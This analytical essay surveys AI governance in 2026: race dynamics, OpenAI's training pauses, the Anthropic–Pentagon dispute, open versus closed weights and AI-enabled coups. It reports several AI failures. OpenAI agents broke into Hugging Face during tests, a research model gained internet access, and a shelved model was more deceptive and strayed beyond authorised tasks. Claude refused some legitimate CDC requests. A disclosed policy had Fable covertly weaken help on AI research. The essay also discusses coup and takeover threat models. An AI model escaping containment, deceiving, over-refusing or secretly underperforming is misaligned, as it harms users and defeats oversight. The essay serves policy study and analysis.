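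OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May. In August the company announced that it would rewrite the framework because its models were reaching the highest thresholds in a text written mostly in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement.

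In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without stronger protection, and made its commitment to delay depend on whether it has a significant lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained the underlying problem a month earlier at the World Economic Forum. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Amodei agreed but added, as Fudenberg and Koh report, that a deal for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

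There is a real argument for pausing only on the condition that a company has a long lead. Such a company can stop for some months and still be ahead, but if it is level with its rivals, stopping may just hand the lead to somebody less careful. The condition also matches the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that can see its rivals' progress takes only as much care as its lead allows.

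That result is also a warning, because a close race produces very little safety in the model. A commitment that applies only to a company with a significant lead will often not apply, because the leading companies are usually close together. The company also has an incentive to build a lead first and slow down later, which is what a racing firm would do anyway. Outsiders can't easily check the size of a lead that depends on unreleased models.

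### Developers that held back

Several times in 2026, OpenAI made large sacrifices for safety while its rivals kept going. Such sacrifices would be rare if competition forced developers to loosen their restrictions.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other projects were waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the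 monitored models.

The break-in was only part of the reason. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company denied the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI had determined that a separate model, Astra, might have "Critical" cyberattack abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on September 1, the first time the company had given it to any model. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

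OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the measures that followed, including sandboxes to contain models during research and alignment tests before staff use the models. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

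These decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down, but they are weaker evidence about refusals. They all concerned the model's own conduct or how well OpenAI could contain it, and a company has selfish reasons to care about both. A model that deceives its user is a worse product, and one that breaks into other companies can expose its developer to legal action. A refusal that protects strangers from a paying customer has no such commercial advantage. The delay from shelving GPT-6.1 was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

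In February 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested whether leading models would try to persuade people of harmful things, and found that rival developers' models had diverged. If competition forced developers to loosen restrictions, the stricter ones should have moved towards the laxer ones. But the test doesn't show how many customers want a model that will do this. If few do, a developer loses almost no revenue by refusing, and the result is weak evidence of how competition affects safeguards that block work many customers would pay for.

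Competition puts more pressure on restrictions in security and biology, because customers do complain about those blocks. Anthropic kept its safeguards in both fields through November while selling one of the strongest models available, and mostly responded to complaints by retuning its classifiers. Competition evidently affected how Anthropic restricted its models but did not make it drop the restrictions. The pressure looks stronger where a single large customer can demand a change and go elsewhere, as when rivals took over Anthropic's military work.

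### How liability and coordination change the payoffs

In the first version of the two-firm example, a firm gains only 5 by dropping safeguards. A law requiring firms to compensate the victims of harm they cause would remove that advantage if the expected payment were more than 5. With a 10% chance of harm, damages of just over 50 would be enough. If victims could prove their case only one time in five, damages would have to exceed 250. Firms can therefore still have an incentive to drop safeguards under a law with high damages if enforcement is weak.

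The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that firms care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses, as liability could require.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the state wins, every developer will have a stronger financial reason to isolate and monitor its models during tests. The effect on public products would be less direct, because the suit concerns agents that attacked on their own during an internal test, not a customer misusing a product. OpenAI's detailed account of the incident helped other developers find similar failures of their own, but a win for the state could make companies publish less about what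 went wrong, because they would expect such accounts to be used against them.

The two firms can coordinate even without a court. Suppose they choose again every month and each values next month's payoff at 90% of this month's. Each keeps its safeguards until it sees that the other has dropped them, and then drops its own for good. A firm that cheats gains 5 a month until its rival notices, and loses 30 a month afterwards. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than 18 months, and a change in what a public model refuses could hardly stay hidden that long. So the conclusion that both firms must drop their safeguards depends heavily on assuming that they choose only once.

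In a real market, a third firm that never had safeguards, such as one selling altered open-weight models, would take customers from the other two whatever they agreed. Retaliating against a firm that breaks the agreement by dropping safeguards also harms the public, so a regulator's fine is a better punishment because it can target only that firm.

Firms that want an explicit agreement face another obstacle, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to sell less. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint safety tests, shared incident reports and agreed pauses among the ways labs could cooperate, and warns that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter them. Joint tests look fairly easy to defend, but an agreement to withhold a product is closer to a restriction of output, a main target of antitrust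 law. Felstead proposes legislation or official guidance to clarify what is allowed, and Anthropic asked US regulators for such guidance in 2024.

Support for common limits grew during 2026. In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing development so that safety research and institutions can catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours combining collective action among labs with government measures that change the labs' incentives. Critics reply that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that is cheap for a large company to follow may keep a small one out of the market.

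The agreement companies have signed is much weaker. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan therefore expects that it won't slow the race, but says it could reduce risk by increasing safety work. In his model, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs respond by racing faster.

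The accord could do more for safeguards than for speed if the companies used their regular meetings to agree on a minimum standard for their products. An auditor could then confirm that a competitor was meeting the standard, and a company would have less reason to fear losing customers by meeting it too. But the accord doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results, so a signatory may be unable to tell whether its rivals are meeting the standard.

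## Whether a developer may restrict military customers

A government that dislikes a safeguard can apply pressure in ways that most customers, who can only complain or buy elsewhere, cannot. In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully.

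### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from facts that neither side disputed. The defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on looser terms than the public gets. Those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a weapon by itself.

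The department accepted those limits for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

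Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that otherwise the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that these threats conflict, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

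The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on March 3, under two statutes. But Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, was still negotiating on March 4. He wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

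### What OpenAI and xAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the February 27 posts. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the department use the company's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established oversight protocols. Anthropic had refused to give this kind of permission. But OpenAI (2026) said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that the company had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

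The two companies relied on different kinds of protection:

| | Claude Gov under Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | Many military uses, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes |
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic can't reach | Only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone |
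| What the developer can check | Almost nothing, because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts | OpenAI runs its own classifiers and can update them |

Anthropic had the stricter promise but almost no means of enforcing it, while OpenAI gave a broader permission but kept more technical control. The difference would matter most for a lawful use that OpenAI considers unacceptable. The "all lawful purposes" clause, read alone, would allow that use, but OpenAI's classifiers might still block it. Keeping the model off edge devices is only a partial barrier to its use in weapons, because a weapon with a network connection could in principle use a model in the cloud.

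In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Anthropic later published his apology for the memo, which he said he had written within hours of the government's announcements.

xAI also agreed to supply the armed forces. Hegseth's January order covered all contracts for AI services, so xAI presumably accepted an "any lawful use" term too.

### Two courts, two answers

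Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because challenges under one of the statutes must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

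The final rulings also had opposite outcomes. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | "An adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
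| Whether Anthropic fits | No, because the law is aimed at covert acts | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The different wording of the statutes explains some of the courts' disagreement, but not their disagreement about motive, because both were looking at the same events. Katsas relied on the timeline, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department kept giving it work. The department went on negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when the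 talks broke down.

Lin relied on what officials wrote. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrusting it, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Scientific American reported that, before the deadline, a senior official had said the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand". That remark suggests an intention to punish Anthropic, but the reason could as easily have been its hard bargaining as its public criticism.

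Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the government's response, but it doesn't explain why the response was so broad. A contract term for military systems gave the government no obvious reason to ban Claude from agencies with no role in national security, or to stop a military contractor from using it for unrelated work. The government conceded in Lin's court that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' other business. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, which excluded Claude from the department's own supply chain.

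The judges also seem to have understood one important incident differently. Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform. Lin found that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

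On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it for defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

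The legal dispute is about whether the government may do more than decline to buy Claude. Neither court ruled that the department had to buy it, or that Anthropic had to sell it without limits. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government could simply not buy the product. The department answered in Lin's court that this would leave Claude inside products it buys from other contractors. That is a real gap, but Lin found that it was not mentioned in Michael's memo and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to address it.

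### The case for letting the government decide

The department's best argument is about democracy. Voters elect the president and Congress, who make the law and answer for how the armed forces use their weapons, but nobody elected Anthropic. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions to the law, the limits on national defence would depend partly on which company had the best model that year. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the think tank America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) he objects to a supplier of something "mission-critical" keeping control over lawful military uses.

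The second argument is practical. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but the call would dangerously delay a commander under missile attack. An enemy whose suppliers can't refuse orders wouldn't face that delay.

This objection is strong against a veto that a supplier can use in the middle of an operation. It is much weaker against a fixed limit that the department knows about in advance, because planners can buy a different model for the excluded work. The government also didn't dispute in Lin's court that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, which further weakens the objection.

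The remaining worry is that Anthropic could train its next model to refuse tasks that the contract allows. Katsas held that the department reasonably feared this. The fear has some basis, because in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. However, the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The department also decides when to deploy each new model, and tests it first. Testing could miss a hidden tendency, but the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

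OpenAI's agreement makes the department's position harder to defend, because a company that runs and updates its own classifiers can block a lawful task more directly than Anthropic ever could with Claude Gov. The department can reply that it agreed to OpenAI's arrangement and did not disagree with OpenAI about acceptable uses. That is a reason to trust OpenAI more than Anthropic, but it means the department objects more to Anthropic's terms and attitude than to a supplier having a veto.

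### The case for letting the supplier refuse

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two prohibitions. For the one on weapons, it argued that the technology isn't good enough. In Anthropic's February statement, Amodei wrote that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do". The German broadcaster DW reported his view that AI systems can't yet be trusted to power deadly weapons without a person in ultimate control.

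A developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, so the department should take a warning about unreliability seriously. But a warning is different from a prohibition, and the armed forces already decide how much unreliability to accept in other weapons. They could test Claude and reach their own conclusion. The reliability argument also depends on the state of the technology, so Anthropic should be willing to say what test results would persuade it to lift the limit.

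On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". A hypothetical example shows why "lawful" may be too weak a standard. Suppose an agency lawfully holds ten million messages, and an analyst can read 200 a day. Reading them all would take 50,000 days of work, so the agency reads only those of people it already suspects. If it used a model that could read them all quickly, people would lose most of their privacy without any change in the law, because that privacy had depended on the shortage of analysts.

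This is Anthropic's strongest argument, because it also answers the point about democracy. If Congress had considered mass analysis by AI and allowed it, a company that refused would be setting its own judgment against that of elected representatives. Where Congress hasn't considered it, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision largely to the executive's lawyers, whose reasoning may be secret. Still, a company is a poor substitute for a legislature, and its refusal covers only its own product. A statute would be better, and would also apply to OpenAI and xAI.

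The last argument is that a supplier may choose what it sells. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier, so the refusal is hard to describe as an attempt to take over military decisions. The D.C. Circuit's ruling formally leaves this freedom intact but makes it riskier to use. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that, under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the same concern. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so it isn't neutral, but its members include the kind of company the rule would affect.

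### Whether the refusal changed what the military could do

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If one of them will provide a model for the two prohibited uses, Anthropic's refusal changes only who supplies it. The speed of OpenAI's deal suggests that the department could replace Claude fairly easily for ordinary work. But the deal is weak evidence that the department could replace Claude for the prohibited uses, because OpenAI also prohibits some uses and keeps its models off devices that might control autonomous weapons.

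The dispute probably had a larger effect on work that Anthropic was happy to support. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but the department gave its staff 180 days to remove the model from every system. Analysts who used it for foreign intelligence had to change tools because of a disagreement about other uses. The government didn't give up Anthropic's technology completely, however. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos in the spring.

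Public evidence can't settle what happened to the two prohibited uses, but an inspector general or a congressional committee with access to classified records could find out a good deal:

- **Demand.** They could check whether any military programme had asked to use Claude for either purpose before February 2026. If none had, the limits weren't yet stopping anything, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them.
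- **Substitution.** If a programme had asked, they could see whether it went ahead with another company's model, and how much later.
- **Enforcement.** They could count how often OpenAI's classifiers blocked a military request, and whether OpenAI then relaxed them. A long record without blocks could mean that nobody tried a forbidden use or that the classifiers missed it, so they would also need to read a sample of the requests.

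The refusal may also affect what other suppliers ask for. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and over a hundred business customers told it they were worried about being associated with it. Lin's injunction prevented much of that damage. Another developer might still leave such limits out of its first draft of a contract, especially when a competitor is ready to take the work. In that case, Anthropic's refusal would have left the armed forces with fewer restrictions than before, and readers couldn't tell why from the contracts alone.

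## Whether few or many should hold powerful systems

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who may set limits on a model that one company controls. Some people would rather nobody had that kind of control, so they want developers to publish powerful models for everyone. Others want only a few accountable companies or governments to hold them. Both groups tend to confuse how restricted a system is with how many people hold it, though the two can vary separately.

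Holding a model, in this sense, means controlling a copy of its weights and so deciding which safeguards run on it. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 through an account in June 2026, but they didn't hold it, because they couldn't decide what its classifiers would block.

| | Few holders | Many holders |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Fable 5, which the public reaches only through Anthropic's classifiers. Main danger: the holder sets limits that suit itself, or one bad decision cuts everybody off | GLM-5.3 as Z.ai published it, with its refusals in place. Main danger: the refusals last only until somebody removes them |
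| Unrestricted | A "helpful-only" model inside a developer. Main danger: a small group uses it to gain power, or does harm that outsiders can't see | One of the 6,000 or so models on Hugging Face with their refusals stripped out. Main danger: anyone who wants to attack other people can use it |

A developer that publishes a restricted model should expect someone to make an unrestricted copy, unless researchers find safeguards that survive publication. A developer that keeps its model private has both versions from the start. Anthropic, for example, can switch off Fable's classifiers for its own staff, so the restrictions control who can use any dangerous abilities the model has, but don't remove them.

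### The case for many holders

An early and unusually complete argument comes from Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, was responding to proposals to license the most capable models. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A model that can tackle almost any problem is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that it will never help with something harmful.
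2. A regulator who wants that guarantee has to keep people away from the model itself and give them a narrow service such as ChatGPT.
3. Anyone with the full model can do far more than a customer of the service. They can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next model faster.
4. People who want power will therefore go after the full model. Rich organisations can train their own, and others can steal one, bribe someone or get themselves hired.

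Howard concludes that only the rich and the unscrupulous would get the most powerful technology, and could become more powerful than any state. A licensing board would itself be a target for capture. He would instead regulate risky uses, require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers.

Howard thinks restrictions would concentrate power, but he also thinks nobody can stop models from spreading. These views are in some tension, because power shouldn't stay concentrated if models are that easy to copy. He answers that models would leak mainly to people willing to steal them, while everyone who obeys the law would go without. That is plausible, at least for a while.

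Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, has held up less well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. Howard could call a test a use, but then a rule about uses would have to apply inside the laboratories, which is much of what he wanted to avoid.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, reached a similar position for more political reasons when Fable 5 came out. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, he argues that such a powerful technology will never settle under one private company's control. He read Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a sign that governments will eventually want either to control AI themselves or to have it open, and he thinks an open ecosystem is much the safer of the two. His prediction about governments may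 be right, but a government could also leave models with several companies and regulate them, as it does with banks, and Lambert doesn't rule that out.

The industry's version is the open letter of July 24, 2026, which Jensen Huang promoted. Fortune (2026) describes Nvidia and Microsoft as its joint leaders. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it and counts 235 signatories. The debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories.

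Besides the savings that Huang emphasised, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that depending on a handful of closed models makes each one a single point of failure, and that outsiders can't always see when a closed model fails or is breached. Organisations that run their own copy also keep it if a supplier changes its mind. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and can't easily trace altered copies. They still think prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

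Many signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and many others build products on models they didn't train. OpenAI's position is less clear. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies wanted more scrutiny of open weights. OpenAI wasn't among the first signatories, but it had signed by July 27. The two positions are compatible, since the letter opposes "premature restrictions" but gives no criteria for when a restriction stops being premature.

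Publishing weights also spreads power less evenly than the letter suggests. If a university and a large cloud company both download a model, the university might run a hundred copies at once and the company a million, so the company can get far more work out of it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't think openness is enough. He proposed an alternative in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and restated it in *d/acc* (2025), where the "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralized", among other words. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to choose ones that don't require trust in a central authority. His example is a future pandemic that people stop with cheap air filters, pocket virus detectors and open-source vaccines, without stay-at-home orders.

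Buterin criticises people who want to spread powerful technology without caring whether it favours attack. He argues that if attacking is easy, either there is a catastrophe or somebody sets himself up as the protector and stays in power permanently. He therefore thinks the safety of having many holders depends on how good a society's defences are, and that the society has to build them before the technology spreads, or at least at the same time.

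The objection he took most seriously was that there may be no time, because very powerful AI could arrive within a few years. He would start with legal liability. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's AI computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two. One way is to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign off every week. The signatures would cover every chip at once, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country or company and leave its rival running.

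This is a clever way to avoid favouritism, because it restricts everyone without choosing who gets to hold the technology. But it gives each of the three bodies a veto over most of the world's AI, and a mistaken halt would be enormously expensive. Buterin considers armed forces the most likely source of a disaster and doubts that ordinary safety rules would bind them. It isn't obvious why they would accept these chips either.

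### The case for few holders

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white (good) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If the physicist Leo Szilard had realised this, he would have had to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, but they would have ignored him unless he gave a reason, and giving one would have spread the secret.

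Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no world body can reliably stop states, and people have a wide range of motives. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He thinks more than one person in a million may want mass destruction and be impossible to deter, so a technology that let any individual destroy a city would cause devastation on this scale.

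Bostrom explores a frightening remedy for this case. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would watch the recordings, and officers would step in when it flagged something. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's output. He doesn't recommend building it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance because he takes them to be well known.

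One of his smaller suggestions is more relevant to AI models. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. Anthropic sells Claude in the same way. Customers get the model's output, while the company keeps the model and monitors what people ask it for.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay replying to Bostrom, argues that his urn of possible technologies also contains antidotes, such as cheap vaccines against engineered viruses. If the urn holds one black ball and its antidote, people who draw one at a time have a 50% chance of drawing the black ball first. If they draw both at once, they are safe. With enough antidotes, faster research by more people lowers the risk. Bans can also mainly restrict peaceful users, because a hostile state ignores them.

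The essay is most convincing in its criticism of Bostrom's remedy, mass surveillance. A government strong enough to watch everybody would have to crush opposition to keep that power, and governments have killed people on an enormous scale before. But the urn calculation assumes that an antidote works as soon as somebody invents it, when a new vaccine takes time to reach most people.

Dario Amodei uses the same delay to argue against the open letter. In his reply, which Anthropic published, he denies ever having wanted a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He says a ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do nothing about misuse, because terrorists don't usually operate through legitimate American businesses. He disagrees with the letter about defence because a capable model might help someone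 turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting people against it would take years even in the best case.

Amodei asks for three measures:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. His greatest fear is an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, and it makes no difference to that fear whether anyone publishes the weights.
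- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks brings Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, with an exemption for weaker ones from startups and universities. He wants this to apply worldwide, and thinks China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

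Testing is the most important of these for the argument about who should hold powerful systems. The same tests would apply to open and closed models, but open models would probably find them harder to pass. Suppose a test finds that an open model and a closed one could both help someone make a dangerous virus. The company that hosts the closed model can add a classifier and try again, but anyone who downloads the open model's weights can run them without one. Amodei mentions some early work on protections that last. Unless that work succeeds, open models would fail at a level of ability where closed ones pass. That is the right result if the danger is real, but it would also leave the most capable models with a few companies, including Amodei's.

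The Next Web calls Amodei's position coherent and "extremely convenient", and points out that the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. David Sacks has warned of regulatory capture, in which companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. These are good reasons not to let Anthropic write or run the tests, but they don't suggest that a dangerous model would pass a fair test.

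### A few people with unrestricted systems

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe a danger that is a problem for both sides of this debate. Coup plotters normally need the obedience of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and cyberattack might do much of their work instead.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the newsletter version of the report, lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to plot a coup. It describes three ways AI could help them. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that others then rely on. Or a few people could have abilities that nobody else can match.

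This weakens the case for having a single trusted authority hold the most powerful systems, because that authority is the obvious place for a coup to start. But it doesn't support removing safeguards either. A model that refuses to help its own developer or government seize power provides some of the protection that disobedient officers used to provide. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which it refused to drop for the Pentagon, is a modest example of such a safeguard.

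Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against misuse by insiders, check models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments buy critical AI from more than one supplier. Sharing systems with several groups, unlike publishing the weights, wouldn't let a terrorist download them.

*AI-enabled coups* is about systems more capable than today's, so no event in 2026 directly confirms it. In the forum discussion of the report, one commenter suggested that a coup carried out with AI makes a takeover by AI itself more likely, because someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI to do the job and can't easily have people check its work. That would give a misaligned system its best opportunity to take over.

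### How few is few enough

Bostrom and Davidson worry about different people, and increasing the number of holders raises the danger Bostrom describes but lowers the one Davidson describes. Suppose, using Bostrom's figure, that one person in a million wants mass destruction, and that one such person with the right model is enough to cause it. If five randomly chosen people hold the model, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is 1 in 200,000. If a million hold it, the chance is about 63%.

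Heads of companies and governments aren't a random sample of people. Few of them want to destroy the world, but they are more likely to be tempted by power. Having five holders instead of one should greatly reduce the danger of a takeover, because anyone who tried it would face four others with comparable systems. Going from five holders to a million adds much less protection, and it gives powerful systems to the people Bostrom fears.

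Small reductions in a large number of holders do little good. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people bent on destruction would lower the risk from an easy weapon by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a disaster would take one such person or many thousands. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three powers of ten. Halving the number of destructive people then covers 0.3 powers of ten, or 10% of the range. If the range spans six, it covers 5%. By the same reasoning, a rule that kept a dangerous model from half of its million downloaders would hardly be worth having.

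So for a model that could cause a catastrophe, several independent holders look safer than one holder or everyone. For weaker models, both dangers are small, and the open letter's arguments about cost and competition should usually outweigh them. Having several holders still carries risks, because companies can collude or race each other, and one government may have power over all of them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, each extra competitor makes the race more dangerous.

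### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research

The clearest test of Howard's warning about who gets the full model came on the day Fable 5 was released. A paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help to anyone working on frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or systems for training large models. Unlike the blocks on security and biology, this restriction would be invisible to users. Anthropic would weaken the answer by altering the prompt, pushing the network's internal activations in a chosen direction or applying a small extra piece of training, rather than having Fable hand the question to another model.

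Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It justified the policy on safety grounds, saying it might otherwise speed up developers who build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It didn't propose to stop using its own best model for the same research. According to Goldman, Howard objected that the leading laboratory would keep advancing the frontier while sabotaging everyone else who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that safety had been an excuse for monopoly.

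Anthropic apologised within about a day. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and programs using the model would receive a reason. Anthropic warned that the change might cause more false positives. Willison welcomed it but wanted the company to drop the restriction on the whole category, which Anthropic kept.

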